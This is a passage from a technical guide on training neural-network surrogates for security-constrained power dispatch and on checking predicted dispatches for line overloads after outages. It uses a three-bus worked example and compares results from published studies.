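4. **Contingencies.** The list includes every generator, line and transformer in the operator's grid, and those in neighbouring grids whose loss shifts significant power into it. Equipment that disconnects together counts as one contingency. Outages that split the grid stay on the list, with the resulting loss of generation or load. The supplier names each outage it leaves out and gives the reason.
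5. **Monitored equipment.** This includes lower-voltage lines and transformers that run parallel to high-voltage ones, and the operator's connections to its neighbours.
6. **Overloads.** Anything more than 0.1 MVA above a limit is a violation, whatever penalty price the training used. If no dispatch can meet every limit, the system reports this to the operator, and the surrogate's worst overload may not exceed that of an exact solution.
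7. **Inputs.** The requirement covers stated ranges of load, generator cost and availability, hourly ratings, and lines out of service. Outside those ranges the operator does not use the surrogate's dispatch.
8. **Results.** The supplier reports the share of dispatches with no violation at all, and the worst overload in MVA together with the outage and the equipment involved.

For the triangle, with DC flows, one fixed rating per line and a 300 MW load, all of this reduces to one condition: bus 1 may generate no more than 150 MW.

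## Training a surrogate to keep lines within their limits

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, a formula that scores each prediction. How well a surrogate keeps lines within their limits after an outage depends mostly on what the loss penalises. It can penalise distance from an exact solver's answer, overloads, or dispatches that bring a line too close to its limit. Most of these penalties make overloads rarer or smaller but do not rule them out.

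### Imitating the solver

The simplest approach is to solve thousands of cases exactly and train the network to reproduce the answers, which are called labels. The usual loss is the mean squared error:

loss = average over generators of (predicted output − solver's output)²

This loss penalizes errors in both directions equally. In the triangle, predictions of 144 MW and 156 MW for bus 1 are both 6 MW from the solver's 150 MW, so they have the same loss. But the 144 MW prediction wastes $180 an hour, and the 156 MW prediction overloads two lines if line 1-3 fails. If a neural network's predictions were too high as often as too low, about half its dispatches would be insecure. Imitating the solver more accurately would make the overloads smaller, but not necessarily less frequent. If ten limits were binding at once and the errors were independent, only about one dispatch in a thousand would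 be secure.

A surrogate with a lower average error can also produce larger line overloads. Chehade and Zhu compared several surrogates on a 9,241-bus grid without outages. A graph neural network trained to imitate the solver had a typical dispatch error of 0.19% of the average generator's output, compared with 1.25% for a network trained without labels but with penalties for overloads. Yet the first network's worst line overload averaged 2.3% of the line's rating, compared with 0.9% for the second. Their costs were almost equal.

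Labels also take a lot of computing to produce. Park and Van Hentenryck solved 10,000 training cases for each of their six grids to test imitation. This took 89 hours of computing for the 300-bus grid and about 26,600 hours, or three years, for the 6,515-bus one.

Imitation guarantees nothing about line limits. Generator limits usually do hold, but only because a fixed formula enforces them.

### Penalising overloads

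A second term in the loss can make the two directions count differently. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints*, use a loss of this form:

loss = w₁ × mean squared error + w₂ × average overload

A line within its limit counts as zero overload. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between the two terms. To reduce the loss, the training program uses the PTDFs and LODFs to calculate how each overload changes with each generator's output. In the triangle, a prediction of 156 MW now has a higher loss than one of 144 MW.

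Once the loss includes a penalty for overloads, the developer can train the network without labels by replacing the squared error with the cost of generation. In this self-supervised training, the network learns to find cheap dispatches by itself. The method saves the years of computing needed to produce labels, but only the overload penalty discourages the network from choosing a cheaper, insecure dispatch.

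Many methods penalize the square of the overload, multiplied by ρ/2 for some weight ρ. In the triangle, letting bus 1 exceed 150 MW by v MW saves $30v an hour and incurs a penalty of ρv² (half of it for each line). The loss is lowest at v = 15/ρ, so with ρ = 5, a perfectly trained network would leave a 3 MW overload. A larger ρ shrinks the overload but never removes it. A penalty proportional to the overload, like MISO's $1,500/MW, avoids this problem because any price above $15/MW holds bus 1 at 150 MW.

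Both forms of the penalty are zero for flows up to the 150 MW limit, while the cost term rewards every megawatt up to that point. Training therefore pushes predictions towards the limit, where a small error can cause an overload. Overload penalties encourage security on cases like those in the training set, but they do not guarantee it for any case.

### Raising the penalties during training

Choosing the weights by hand is difficult, and penalty methods are very sensitive to them, as Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer*. Lagrangian training adjusts them automatically. Each limit gets its own weight λ, called a multiplier, which rises for as long as the network keeps violating that limit. One common version, the augmented Lagrangian method, uses this loss:

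loss = cost + Σ λ × overload + (ρ/2) Σ overload²

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the neural network's weights with the multipliers fixed. The second raises each multiplier by ρ times the remaining overload.

In the triangle with ρ = 5 and both multipliers at zero, the first round ends with the same 3 MW overload as before. Each multiplier then rises by 5 × 3 = 15. In the next round, another megawatt at bus 1 still saves $30 but adds 15 to the loss for each of the two lines. This cancels the saving, so the overload falls to zero without a larger ρ.

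A neural network has to handle thousands of cases with the same weights, though, and the simplest Lagrangian methods also use the same multipliers for all of them. Suppose the generator at bus 3 costs $60/MWh in some cases. Another megawatt at bus 1 then saves $40, so the right multiplier is 20, and a multiplier of 15 would leave a 1 MW overload.

Zhang and colleagues used shared multipliers on the AC problem, without outages. Their network predicts generator outputs and voltages, and a built-in power flow solver calculates the remaining quantities, so supply and demand balance almost exactly. After every 25 passes through the training data, the method raises each multiplier in proportion to the total violation of its limit. On grids of 57, 118 and 189 buses, the better of their two versions broke fewer than 0.01 limits per test case on average, counting generator, voltage and line limits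 together. But on an 89-bus grid, it broke about 2.2 of the 646 limits per case, and the other methods with a built-in power flow solver did no better.

On the 89-bus grid, dispatches from a Lagrangian method with no power flow solver in the network cost 44% less than the true optimum, but only because they badly violated the power balance. Lagrange multipliers are therefore not a substitute for building constraints into the network where that is possible.

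### PDL-SCOPF: separate networks for the dispatch and the multipliers

Park and Van Hentenryck's surrogate, PDL-SCOPF (PDL stands for primal-dual learning), combines these ideas for the preventive DC problem with generator and line outages. A primal network predicts the dispatch, and a dual network predicts the multipliers for each case separately. Only the primal network is needed after training.

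The primal network computes a dispatch and scores it as follows:

1. Four fully connected layers take the loads, generator costs and maximum outputs, and produce a first dispatch within the generators' limits.
2. A power-balance layer makes total generation equal the load. If generation is too low, every generator moves the same fraction of the way to its maximum. If it is too high, every generator moves the same fraction of the way to its minimum.
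3. A binary-search layer works out how the surviving generators respond to each generator loss.
4. PTDFs and LODFs give the flow on every line before any outage and after every listed one. The overloads enter the cost at a fixed price, with a penalty coefficient of 1,500.

The power-balance layer does not account for line limits. Suppose the first step in the triangle returns 140 MW for bus 1 and 130 MW for bus 3. Generation is 30 MW short, and the two generators have 430 MW of unused capacity, so each moves 30/430, or about 7%, of the way to its maximum. Bus 1 ends at 154.7 MW and bus 3 at 145.3 MW. The layer has turned a secure output for bus 1 into one that overloads two lines by 4.7 MW after an outage of line 1-3. The layer therefore has to be present during training, not just added afterwards. The training loss then depends on the dispatch that leaves the layer, so the network can learn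 to choose a first dispatch that is secure after the layer adjusts it.

With the binary-search layer, the network does not have to predict a separate dispatch for every generator loss, which would require about 449,000 outputs on the 6,515-bus grid. The layer adapts the binary search from the exact algorithm but omits its requirement that the surviving generators have enough spare capacity to replace the lost one. It accepts any dispatch the network produces, so supply falls short if the surviving generators cannot cover the loss even at full response.

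The multipliers in PDL-SCOPF are meant to prevent that shortfall. The dual network predicts one multiplier for each generator outage, and it applies only to the power balance after that outage. Line limits have no multipliers, so only the fixed penalty directly discourages overloads.

Training runs for 20 rounds and uses no solver solutions. Each round updates the primal network 2,000 times with the dual network frozen, then updates the dual network 2,000 times towards its own previous multipliers plus a term proportional to the remaining imbalance. The weight on squared imbalances doubles after any round that doesn't reduce the largest imbalance by at least 10%.

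Park and Van Hentenryck tested the result on 1,000 exactly solved cases per grid and compared it with three simpler ways of training the same primal network. The first imitated the solver. The second also penalised power imbalances after generator losses. The third minimised the cost, including the overload price, with a fixed penalty for imbalances and no dual network. The cost gaps below are means relative to the cost of the exact solution, and both costs include the overload price.

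| Buses | Imitation | Imitation with balance penalty | Cost with fixed penalties | PDL-SCOPF | PDL-SCOPF training time | Time per dispatch (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 26 min | 5.1 |
| 1,354 | 13.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 36 min | 5.1 |
| 1,888 | 22.1% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 43 min | 5.1 |
| 3,022 | 159.1% | 8.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1 h 7 min | 5.8 |
| 4,917 | 47.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1 h 59 min | 8.0 |
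| 6,515 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 2 h 54 min | 10.6 |

PDL-SCOPF had the smallest gap on every grid except the 300-bus one. It also balanced supply and load after every generator loss in the tests, while plain imitation failed to for up to 17% of generator losses on a grid. Imitation's 159% gap on the 3,022-bus grid probably consists mostly of overload penalties, since generation costs alone are unlikely to differ that much when the network was trained to match the solver's outputs.

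Park and Van Hentenryck conclude that PDL-SCOPF produces predictions with "no constraints violations". This claim covers the hard constraints, which are power balance, generator limits and the generators' automatic response. It does not cover line overloads, because their formulation treats thermal limits as soft constraints.

The cost gap gives only indirect evidence about overloads. Suppose generation on a large grid costs $1 million an hour and the penalty coefficient is about $1,500 per megawatt. A mean gap of 0.8% is then $8,000, which equals the penalty for about 5 MW of overload in every case, or for 530 MW in one case out of a hundred and none in the rest. The gap could also come entirely from more expensive generation, with no overload.

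A figure of the overloads, or slacks, on the 1,354-bus grid gives more direct evidence. It shows each line's total overload across the intact grid, 193 generator losses and 1,430 line losses, averaged over test cases. PDL-SCOPF has the smallest overloads of all the methods, and they occur on only a few lines. They are even smaller than those in the exact solutions, which suggests that the solver sometimes left an overload in place because avoiding it would have cost more. This is encouraging, but the figure covers only one of the six grids, and an average over test cases cannot show the worst overload in any single case. A buyer would have to compute the worst overload separately, along with the outage and equipment involved, to get the last item of the specification.

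PDL-SCOPF is built so that generators always stay within their limits and, as long as there is enough capacity, power is balanced before any outage. Training only encourages power balance after a generator is lost, but the tests found no failures. Training also only encourages lines to stay within their limits, and there is much less published evidence on how well they do.

### Training on several line outages at once

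Storms and earthquakes can take out several lines at once. Security against the loss of any k lines is called N-k security, and the number of combinations grows quickly with k. The standard 118-bus test grid, with 186 lines, has 17,205 possible pairs and 1,055,240 possible triples. Labels for such problems are very hard to produce, so self-supervised training is especially useful.

Giraud, Rajaei and Cremer (2024), in *Constraint-driven deep learning for N-k security constrained optimal power flow*, put every combination of line outages into the loss. They use a generalised LODF. The single-line formula divides by 1 − φ, where φ is the line's own share of a transfer between its ends. When several lines fail, power leaving one would partly have gone to the others, so the division becomes a matrix inverse that accounts for all of them together:

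LODF = Φ_MO (I − Φ_OO)⁻¹

Here Φ_OO holds the shares among the lost lines, Φ_MO holds the shares from the lost lines to the monitored ones, and I is the identity matrix. Stacking these matrices for all the outages gives one very large matrix, and multiplying it once by the pre-outage flows gives every flow after every outage.

That matrix would normally need too much memory for training, but almost all of its entries are zero, because each outage depends only on the flows of the few lines that fail. Flows within their limits also add nothing to the penalty, so Giraud and colleagues first compute all the flows without storing the information needed for training, then repeat the computation for only the overloaded ones, usually under 1% of the total. For five simultaneous outages on a 39-bus grid, this cut memory use a hundredfold and made computing the gradients eight times faster.

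The network also contains a layer that replaces the predicted dispatch with the closest one guaranteed to meet the power balance, generator limits and line limits of the intact grid. Training only penalises violations of the limits after an outage, and the paper acknowledges that enforcing them "remains a challenge".

Their tests compared the network with a solver that repeatedly added the 20 most critical outages to its problem, for three rounds. These are the violation rates on the 118-bus grid:

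| Lines lost | Network | Solver with selected outages | Network's cost relative to solver | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08% | 0.91% | +2.51% | 158× |
| 2 | 1.70% | 1.03% | −6.13% | 173× |
| 3 | 2.64% | 5.88% | −5.29% | 27× |

For triples, the network's dispatch was cheaper and more secure than that of the solver, which considered at most 60 of the million combinations. For pairs, the network's dispatch cost 6% less but led to more violations, so it is not clearly an improvement.

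The violation rates are hard to interpret because the paper describes them in one place as a share of test dispatches and elsewhere as a share of outage cases. If they are shares of outage cases, a rate of 1.08% across 186 single outages means that the average dispatch violates line limits after about two of them. Outages that split the grid make the rates harder still to interpret, because Giraud and colleagues set the LODFs for these to zero, as if no power shifted to other lines. These outages account for 15% of triples on the 118-bus grid and 35% on the 39-bus grid.

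The preventive test by Chehade and Zhu directly compares imitation with penalties. The baseline trained by imitation was secure in only 1.4% of cases, while the one adapted from this penalty method was secure in 15.7%. Penalties helped, but the surrogate still failed in 84% of cases, which is far too many to use it without repair.

Giraud and colleagues found that, on the 118-bus grid, the network trained on triple outages was more secure against single and double outages than networks trained for those. This is probably because surviving a triple outage requires more spare capacity on the lines, which also absorbs prediction errors when only one line fails. Training on triple outages can therefore help even an operator who needs only N-1 security, but the resulting dispatch cost 2.5% more than that of the network trained on single outages.

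Their method covers only line outages, and any change in the grid's layout changes the LODFs and requires retraining.

### Training against the worst outage

If the loss sums overloads over many outages, training can lower it by fixing many small overloads while leaving a large one. Adversarial training focuses on the worst outage instead. It alternates between an "attacker", which searches for the outage most damaging to the current dispatch, and a "defender", which adjusts the dispatch to withstand it.

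*Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Donti, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) applied this to the AC equations with up to three simultaneous losses of lines or generators. The method optimises one dispatch for one situation rather than training a network to predict dispatches for different loads, so it would have to run again for the next interval. It also allows small adjustments to the generators after an outage, which a strictly preventive dispatch does not. The same alternation could train a surrogate if the defender's step adjusted the network's weights instead of a single dispatch.

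The attacker cannot try all 38 billion sets of three outages on the 4,622-node grid, so it uses gradients. Gradients require outages that vary smoothly, which is why Donti and colleagues allow partial outages. A line that is half out has half its normal ability to carry power. The attacker can spread the equivalent of up to three full outages over any number of lines and generators. It takes up to ten steps in the direction that does the most damage, and then the defender takes one step.

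The triangle shows how this could miss an overload. With bus 1 at 156 MW, the path through bus 2 carries 52 MW when line 1-3 is intact, 78 MW when it is half out, and 156 MW when it is fully out. If the attacker's measure of damage counted only overloads, it would stay at zero until line 1-3 was 98% out. Before that point the attacker would have no gradient to follow, so it might never find the full outage. Donti and colleagues use a broader measure that includes generation costs after the outage, which can provide a gradient before any line is overloaded. Their attacks can still end in combinations that don't correspond to any real outage. On a 14-node grid, the worst "double" outage they found was a mixture of partial outages on several lines.

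The method took 21 minutes on a laptop for the 4,622-node grid. Donti and colleagues then counted violations in a commercial power flow program, comparing their dispatch with one that ignored outages and one from an N-1 solver:

| Lines or generators lost | Outages tested | Violations, outages ignored | Violations, N-1 solver | Violations, adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,133 | 59 | 37 | 36 |
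| 2 | 359,712 | 10,572 | 4,005 | 3,580 |
| 3 | 428,730 | 4,086 | 5,391 | 1,122 |

The adversarial method greatly reduced violations for triple outages and matched the N-1 solver for single ones. It still left 36 violations for single outages, though some may be impossible to prevent. Of its 1,122 violations for triple outages, 191 did not occur under the dispatch that ignored outages. The method keeps the intact grid feasible but can't guarantee that limits hold after an outage, because the attacker may not find the worst one.

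For N-1 security with DC flows, one multiplication by the line outage distribution factors (LODFs) gives every flow after every single-line outage. The training loss can then penalize the largest overload without a gradient search for the worst outage. A gradient search makes more sense when there are too many combinations of outages to list, or when each outage needs a slow AC calculation.

### Training with tighter limits

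The methods so far train the network against the true line limits, where the cheapest secure dispatch lies. Zhao and colleagues train it against slightly stricter limits, an approach they call preventive learning. The solver uses the stricter limits to produce the labels, and the penalty applies once a prediction exceeds them. A prediction can then miss its target by a small amount and still stay within the true limits.

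With a 5 MW margin in the triangle, training treats the limits on lines 1-2 and 2-3 as 145 MW. The target for bus 1 becomes 145 MW, and bus 3 makes the other 155 MW. This costs $10,650 an hour, $150 more than the cheapest secure dispatch, but lets the surrogate overshoot by up to 5 MW without causing an overload. The earlier 6 MW error would still cause one, because it would put bus 1 at 151 MW. The margin has to cover the worst error rather than the average one, and each extra megawatt of margin adds $30 an hour.

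A margin can also be too wide. Suppose maintenance limited the generator at bus 3 to 160 MW. Bus 1 would have to supply at least 140 MW, so any margin above 10 MW would leave the training problem without a solution. If the load rose to 310 MW, bus 1 would have to supply at least 150 MW, leaving no room for a margin.

Zhao and colleagues calculate the widest margin by which they can tighten the limits and still leave a solution for every load in the stated range. For each load, they find the dispatch that leaves the most room at its tightest limit, as a percentage of that limit. The smallest of these percentages becomes the margin for all loads. Widening the load range in the specification can therefore remove most of the margin, even if it adds only one difficult load. The calculation leaves out limits that no dispatch in the range could reach, since tightening those serves no purpose.

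The network could still exceed the tighter limits by more than the margin, so a further calculation bounds how far its output can exceed them for any load in the range. If that bound is no larger than the margin, every dispatch is guaranteed to respect the original limits. If it is larger, the training procedure finds the load that causes the worst violation, solves more cases with similar loads, adds them to the training set and retrains the network. This is also adversarial training, but it searches over loads instead of outages.

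On grids of 30, 118 and 300 buses, the resulting surrogate met every limit in the tests, and its dispatches cost less than 0.19% more than the optimum. It was up to 228 times faster than the solver. However, the tests did not include outages. Preventive security would add a limit for every line after every outage, and both the margin and the bound would have to account for all of these limits. The smallest margin across so many limits could easily be close to zero.

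*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) adds proved worst-case violations to the training loss. For the network that predicts generator outputs, however, this works only for generator power and voltage, not line flows.

Tightening is the only training method here that can come with a guarantee for line limits over a whole range of loads, but only when the proof succeeds. Even without the proof, it takes little computation and keeps small errors from pushing lines over their limits. A developer can also combine it with any of the penalties above.

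### Making the network a solver

Chehade and Zhu's own design, which was secure in every case of their preventive test, corrects violations when the operator runs the network, so it does not depend on training to meet the limits. Each layer performs one step of the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, a standard optimisation algorithm. The step raises the multiplier on every violated limit and then adjusts the dispatch in response, much as Lagrangian training does, but for the actual case being solved. The network repeats the same layer until the dispatch stops changing. Chehade and Zhu prove that, for a convex problem such as the DC problem with line outages, the resulting dispatch is optimal and feasible however the network was trained.

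In the experiments, training sets only two numbers, which control step size. On the three congested test grids, training roughly halved the number of repetitions needed. On the 300-bus grid without outages, the trained version needed about 2,000 repetitions at 1.5 to 2 milliseconds each, or 3 to 4 seconds in total. That is hundreds of times slower than PDL-SCOPF on a grid of the same size, but still fast enough for a five-minute interval.

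The guarantee holds only once the repetitions have converged, so stopping early can leave an overload. It also does not cover the generators' automatic response after a generator loss, because the binary variables make that problem non-convex. Exact solvers take hours to solve that problem on large grids, and a surrogate would save the most time there.

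## Checking a predicted dispatch for overloads after every outage

Even a well-trained surrogate can return an insecure dispatch, but an operator can detect this before using the dispatch. The predicted generator outputs are enough for a routine calculation of every line flow after every listed outage. On grids with thousands of buses, a good program does this in well under a second with DC flows and in a few seconds with AC flows. The check therefore fits into a five-minute interval, even when finding the best dispatch takes hours.

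### The DC check, step by step

The program needs the dispatch, the loads, the line ratings for that hour, the list of outages, and the PTDF and LODF matrices for the lines now in service.

1. Confirm that generation equals load and that every generator is within its limits.
2. Multiply the PTDFs by the net injection at each bus (generation minus load). This gives the flow on every line before any outage, to compare with the normal ratings.
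3. For each line outage, multiply the lost line's flow by its LODF for each remaining line, and add the result to that line's flow.
4. For each generator outage, set the lost generator to zero and use a binary search to find the primary response that restores the balance. If the surviving generators can't cover the loss, record a shortfall. Otherwise multiply the changes in output by the PTDFs and add the results to the flows from step 2.
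5. Compare the flows from steps 3 and 4, in both directions, with the emergency ratings.
6. List every overload by size, with the line and the outage.

Outages that split the grid need separate treatment. When several lines disconnect together, the matrix version of the LODF from the previous section replaces step 3.

If the list in step 6 is cut too short, one severe outage may fill it, leaving out the others. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (Westerbeck, van Dijk and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by first keeping the worst few lines for each outage and then ranking those.

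The ratings in step 5 may differ from the ones used in training. Park and Van Hentenryck, for example, apply the same limit to a line before and after an outage. A check that used their limits would flag some flows that the emergency ratings allow.

For the triangle dispatch with 156 MW from bus 1 and 144 MW from bus 3, the check gives these flows in MW. Both before and after an outage, the limits are 220 MW on line 1-3 and 150 MW on the other two lines.

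| Lost element | Line 1-3 | Line 1-2 | Line 2-3 | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 52 | 52 | None |
| Line 1-3 | – | 156 | 156 | 6 MW on each line |
| Line 1-2 | 156 | – | 0 | None |
| Line 2-3 | 156 | 0 | – | None |
| Generator at bus 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Generator at bus 3 | 200 | 100 | 100 | None |

Thirteen of the 15 flows are within their limits. The other two are the overloads that the surrogate's small error caused, and the operator now knows their size, their location and the outage that triggers them.

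### Why checking is cheaper than solving

Park and Van Hentenryck's 6,515-bus grid has 9,037 lines and 7,131 listed outages, so the check compares about 64 million flows with their limits. Line outages account for 58.5 million of these flows, each of which takes one multiplication and one addition. The 657 generator outages account for only 5.9 million flows but require most of the arithmetic, because every surviving generator may change its output. Computing these flows directly takes about 4 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in less than a second.

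A solver has to do much more because the outputs aren't given. It must compute all 684 together, and changing one can shift the flow on every line after every outage. It must also determine the 449,400 binary variables for primary response. When the dispatch is already known, the binary search in step 4 determines all of these variables without any optimisation.

The exact algorithm runs the same check at the end of every round. On the 6,515-bus grid, it needed fewer than seven rounds on average, but the average solve took 9,561 seconds. It probably spent almost all of that time choosing dispatches rather than checking them.

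### Measured run times

Westerbeck and colleagues, several of whom work for the European grid operators Elia and TenneT, timed DC calculations on a 9,241-bus grid with 14,384 outages. This amounts to 231 million flows, over three times as many as on the 6,515-bus grid. For AC calculations, Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian*, compared two new solvers for graphics processors (GPUs) with an existing program, LightSim2Grid, on a 2,869-bus grid with 3,804 outages. Multiplying out their published rates gives the time for one pass through all the outages:

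| Calculation | Buses | Hardware | Time for all outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC, general-purpose program | 9,241 | 96 processor cores | 134 s |
| DC, Westerbeck and colleagues | 9,241 | 96 processor cores | 11 ms |
| DC, Westerbeck and colleagues | 9,241 | 1 GPU | 1 ms |
| AC, LightSim2Grid | 2,869 | 1 processor core | 8.9 s |
| AC, LightSim2Grid | 2,869 | 80 processor cores | 0.48 s |
| AC, faster solver of Hunkemöller and colleagues | 2,869 | 1 GPU | 0.59 s |
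| AC, more reliable solver of Hunkemöller and colleagues | 2,869 | 1 GPU | 1.3 s |

The general-purpose DC program is slow because it solves a new system of equations for every outage instead of reusing the distribution factors. The fast DC times come from long runs over many grid layouts, which spread out the set-up time, so checking a single dispatch would take somewhat longer. The AC times exclude loading the data. The GPU solvers don't yet handle generator outages.

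An operator who issues one dispatch every five minutes still has time to check every outage. Even if an AC power flow took ten times as long on the 6,515-bus grid as on the 2,869-bus one, a single core would check all 7,131 outages in under three minutes, and the work is easy to divide among many cores.

### What the DC check misses

DC flows leave out reactive power, losses and voltage changes, so they can differ from full AC flows by up to 10%, according to Westerbeck and colleagues. A line that carries 150 MW in the DC check might actually carry 165 MW. To allow for errors of that size, a DC check of the triangle would have to flag any flow above about 136 MW on lines 1-2 and 2-3, and so would also flag the cheapest secure dispatch.

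A bigger gap is that DC calculations leave out voltage changes. *Voltage-Sensitive Distribution Factors for Contingency Analysis and Topology Optimization* (Titz, Witthaut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which opening a switch splits a substation in two, and the voltage in one half falls from 225 to 198 kV. The paper's method predicts 201 kV. It runs one AC power flow on the intact grid, linearizes the AC equations around that solution, and derives factors that work much like LODFs but also track voltage. On the 2,869-bus grid, it handles 1.5 million outages per second. It is least accurate for reactive power and when voltages go outside their limits, although it usually still predicts that a violation will occur.

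Grid engineers commonly screen all outages with DC factors and then run AC power flows only on the flagged ones, a procedure described in *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems with Applications to Adaptive Grid Partitioning* (2021). This saves time, but the screen may miss an outage that mainly lowers voltages. Given the run times above, screening is hard to justify for a single dispatch, because an operator can run the AC calculation for every outage. DC checks are more useful for checking thousands of dispatches, as in training.

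An AC check usually uses the Newton-Raphson method. The program guesses the voltages, calculates how far the resulting injections are from the required ones, solves a linear approximation for a correction, and repeats. Hunkemöller and colleagues started from the intact grid's voltages and needed only four rounds for most outages. After solving for the voltages, the program compares them with their limits, and the apparent power or current on each line with its rating.

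This check needs information that a DC surrogate does not supply, such as the generators' voltage settings and a rule for which generators cover the losses. It also needs the generators' reactive power limits, since a generator that reaches its limit can no longer hold its voltage. Titz and colleagues switched these limits off for their accuracy tests, which is reasonable for comparing methods but not for approving a dispatch.

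Even a full AC power flow describes only the state the grid settles into. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) proposes an additional screen for severe overloads that last from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds after a fault.

### When the AC calculation does not converge

Sometimes the Newton-Raphson corrections never settle. One possible reason is that no solution exists. Ignoring losses, the real power that a line can carry between two buses is

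P = V₁V₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂) / x

and the sine cannot exceed 1, so there is a maximum. In the triangle, the two routes from bus 1 to bus 3 have a combined reactance of 2/3. Losing line 1-3 leaves only the path through bus 2, with a reactance of 2, so the maximum falls by two thirds. If the dispatch requires more than that, the grid cannot deliver it and the voltage collapses. The DC formula has no maximum, so a DC check would return ordinary-looking flows for the same outage.

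The other possibility is that a solution exists and the solver failed to find it. On the same 3,804 outages, the faster GPU solver of Hunkemöller and colleagues converged for about 90% and the more reliable one for about 99%, so most of the faster solver's failures were on outages that had a solution. They recommend the faster solver only for screening.

A program that skips such cases and reports no overloads is dangerous, because the skipped outages may be the worst ones. Even a 1% failure rate would leave about 38 outages unchecked. The operator should rerun them with a more robust method and treat any that still fail as violations. *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025), which studied 57,122 single and double outages, similarly counts a case as insecure if its optimal power flow diverges.

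### Missed overloads and false alarms

Some researchers have trained neural networks to do the checking too. These networks can miss an overload or raise a false alarm, and the two errors have very different consequences.

After a false alarm, the operator can run the exact check, which takes seconds. Acting on the alarm without checking makes the dispatch more expensive than necessary. But nobody notices a missed overload until the outage happens and the line is overloaded. The line's protection may then disconnect it, and the failure can spread as it did in 2011.

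Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a screener. If 99% of dispatches are secure, a network that labels every dispatch secure is 99% accurate but misses all the insecure ones.

### A screener that cannot miss an overload in the DC model

Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks*, built a network that never labels an insecure case secure, at least in the DC model. It takes the net injections at all the buses and returns one answer, secure or insecure, for the whole list of outages.

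The guarantee depends on the shape of the secure region. In the DC model every line limit is a linear inequality, so if two sets of injections are secure, any average of them is secure too. A region with this property is convex. An input-convex neural network has restricted weights (those between hidden layers cannot be negative), which makes the region that it passes convex as well. It is then practical to find the worst case that the network would pass:

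1. Write each post-outage limit as aⱼ·x ≤ bⱼ, where x is the vector of injections.
2. For each limit, find zⱼ, the largest value of aⱼ·x among all the injections that the network passes. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver can find the true maximum.
3. Take r, the largest of the ratios zⱼ/bⱼ.
4. Replace the network f(x) with f(rx), which shrinks the region that it passes by a factor of r.

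Suppose a screener for the triangle passes every output at bus 1 up to 156 MW. The true limit is 150 MW, so r is 156/150, or 1.04. The rescaled network classifies an output of g as the old one classified 1.04g, so it passes nothing above 150 MW.

With many injections, shrinking the region in every direction rejects a lot of secure cases. The experiment by Christianson and colleagues has 26 dimensions, so shrinking the region by a factor of 1.04 removes almost two thirds of its volume. They therefore apply the scaling during training, so that the network learns a shape that needs little shrinking where the data lie.

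In 2,000 test cases on a 39-bus grid with pairs of line outages, the method's network missed no insecure case and wrongly flagged 2% to 5% of the secure ones. It was 10 to 20 times faster than checking every limit. Ordinary neural networks wrongly flagged 0.5% to 1% of secure cases but missed 1% to 3% of insecure ones, even when training penalised misses more heavily.

The guarantee covers line limits in the DC model, for a fixed grid layout, fixed ratings and a particular list of outages. The list left out outage pairs that split the grid and pairs that caused an overload in more than 90% of cases, which an operator would have to handle separately. It also left out generator outages. The guarantee holds only inside a box slightly larger than the range of the data, and the neural network flags any input outside it. Injections that never varied in the data were dropped from the inputs, so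 the guarantee assumes they stay constant. If ratings change every hour, the scaling has to be recomputed each time.

The speedup is of little use for N-1 security, since the exact DC check already takes a fraction of a second. A screener is easier to justify for multiple outages, because the 6,474 line outages on the 6,515-bus grid form about 21 million pairs, or 189 billion flows to check. But even on the 39-bus grid, training required solving 3,613 optimisation problems in each of 9,500 rounds, and Christianson and colleagues leave larger grids to future work.

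### One network for AC flows after any line outage

Two papers from September 2026 replace the AC power flow itself with a neural network, trained only on the intact grid and then reused for every line outage. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* tests this approach on a grid with 118 buses, and Rahman and Kekatos (2026), in *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model*, extend it to a synthetic Texas grid with 6,717 buses.

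Like the LODF formula, the method represents an outage by keeping the lost line in the model and adding injections at its two ends. In the AC equations, these injections depend on the voltages after the outage, which are unknown. The program therefore starts with the intact grid's voltages, calculates the flow the lost line would carry, adds it to the injections, uses the neural network to predict new voltages, and repeats until the voltages stop changing.

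With DC flows in the triangle and 156 MW from bus 1, the extra injection for the loss of line 1-3 starts at 104 MW. Two thirds of any extra injection flows over line 1-3 itself, so the next values are 173 and 220 MW, and they approach 312 MW. With 312 MW injected, line 1-2 carries 52 + 312/3 = 156 MW, as in the LODF calculation. Rahman and Kekatos prove that in the DC model each round multiplies the remaining error by the share of a transfer between the line's ends that the line itself carries, which is two thirds here. Convergence is therefore slow for lines that have only weak alternative paths.

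The example also shows why the network needs training data with injections outside the generators' limits. At the end, the injection at bus 1 is 156 + 312 = 468 MW, well above what its generator can produce. For the Texas grid, Rahman and Kekatos added 120,000 training cases from this wider range to 1,800 ordinary ones.

On the 118-bus grid, the iteration converged for all 177 line outages tested. For many outages, the errors stayed close to those for the intact grid, but they grew when the outage was on a line to which the network was most sensitive. On the Texas grid, the mean squared voltage error was below 0.3%, and the error in the injections implied by the predicted voltages was below 6%. An injection error is not the same as a line-flow error, but 6% of 150 MW would be 9 MW, more than the overload in the triangle. The tests in both papers measure voltages and injections, not how many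 overloads the network finds or misses.

The 118-bus paper includes a certificate, but it covers only convergence. It proves that the iteration will settle on an answer, not that the answer is correct. The proof succeeded for all but three of the 177 lines, although the abstract describes it as holding for all of them. Rahman and Kekatos also bound the error of the final voltages:

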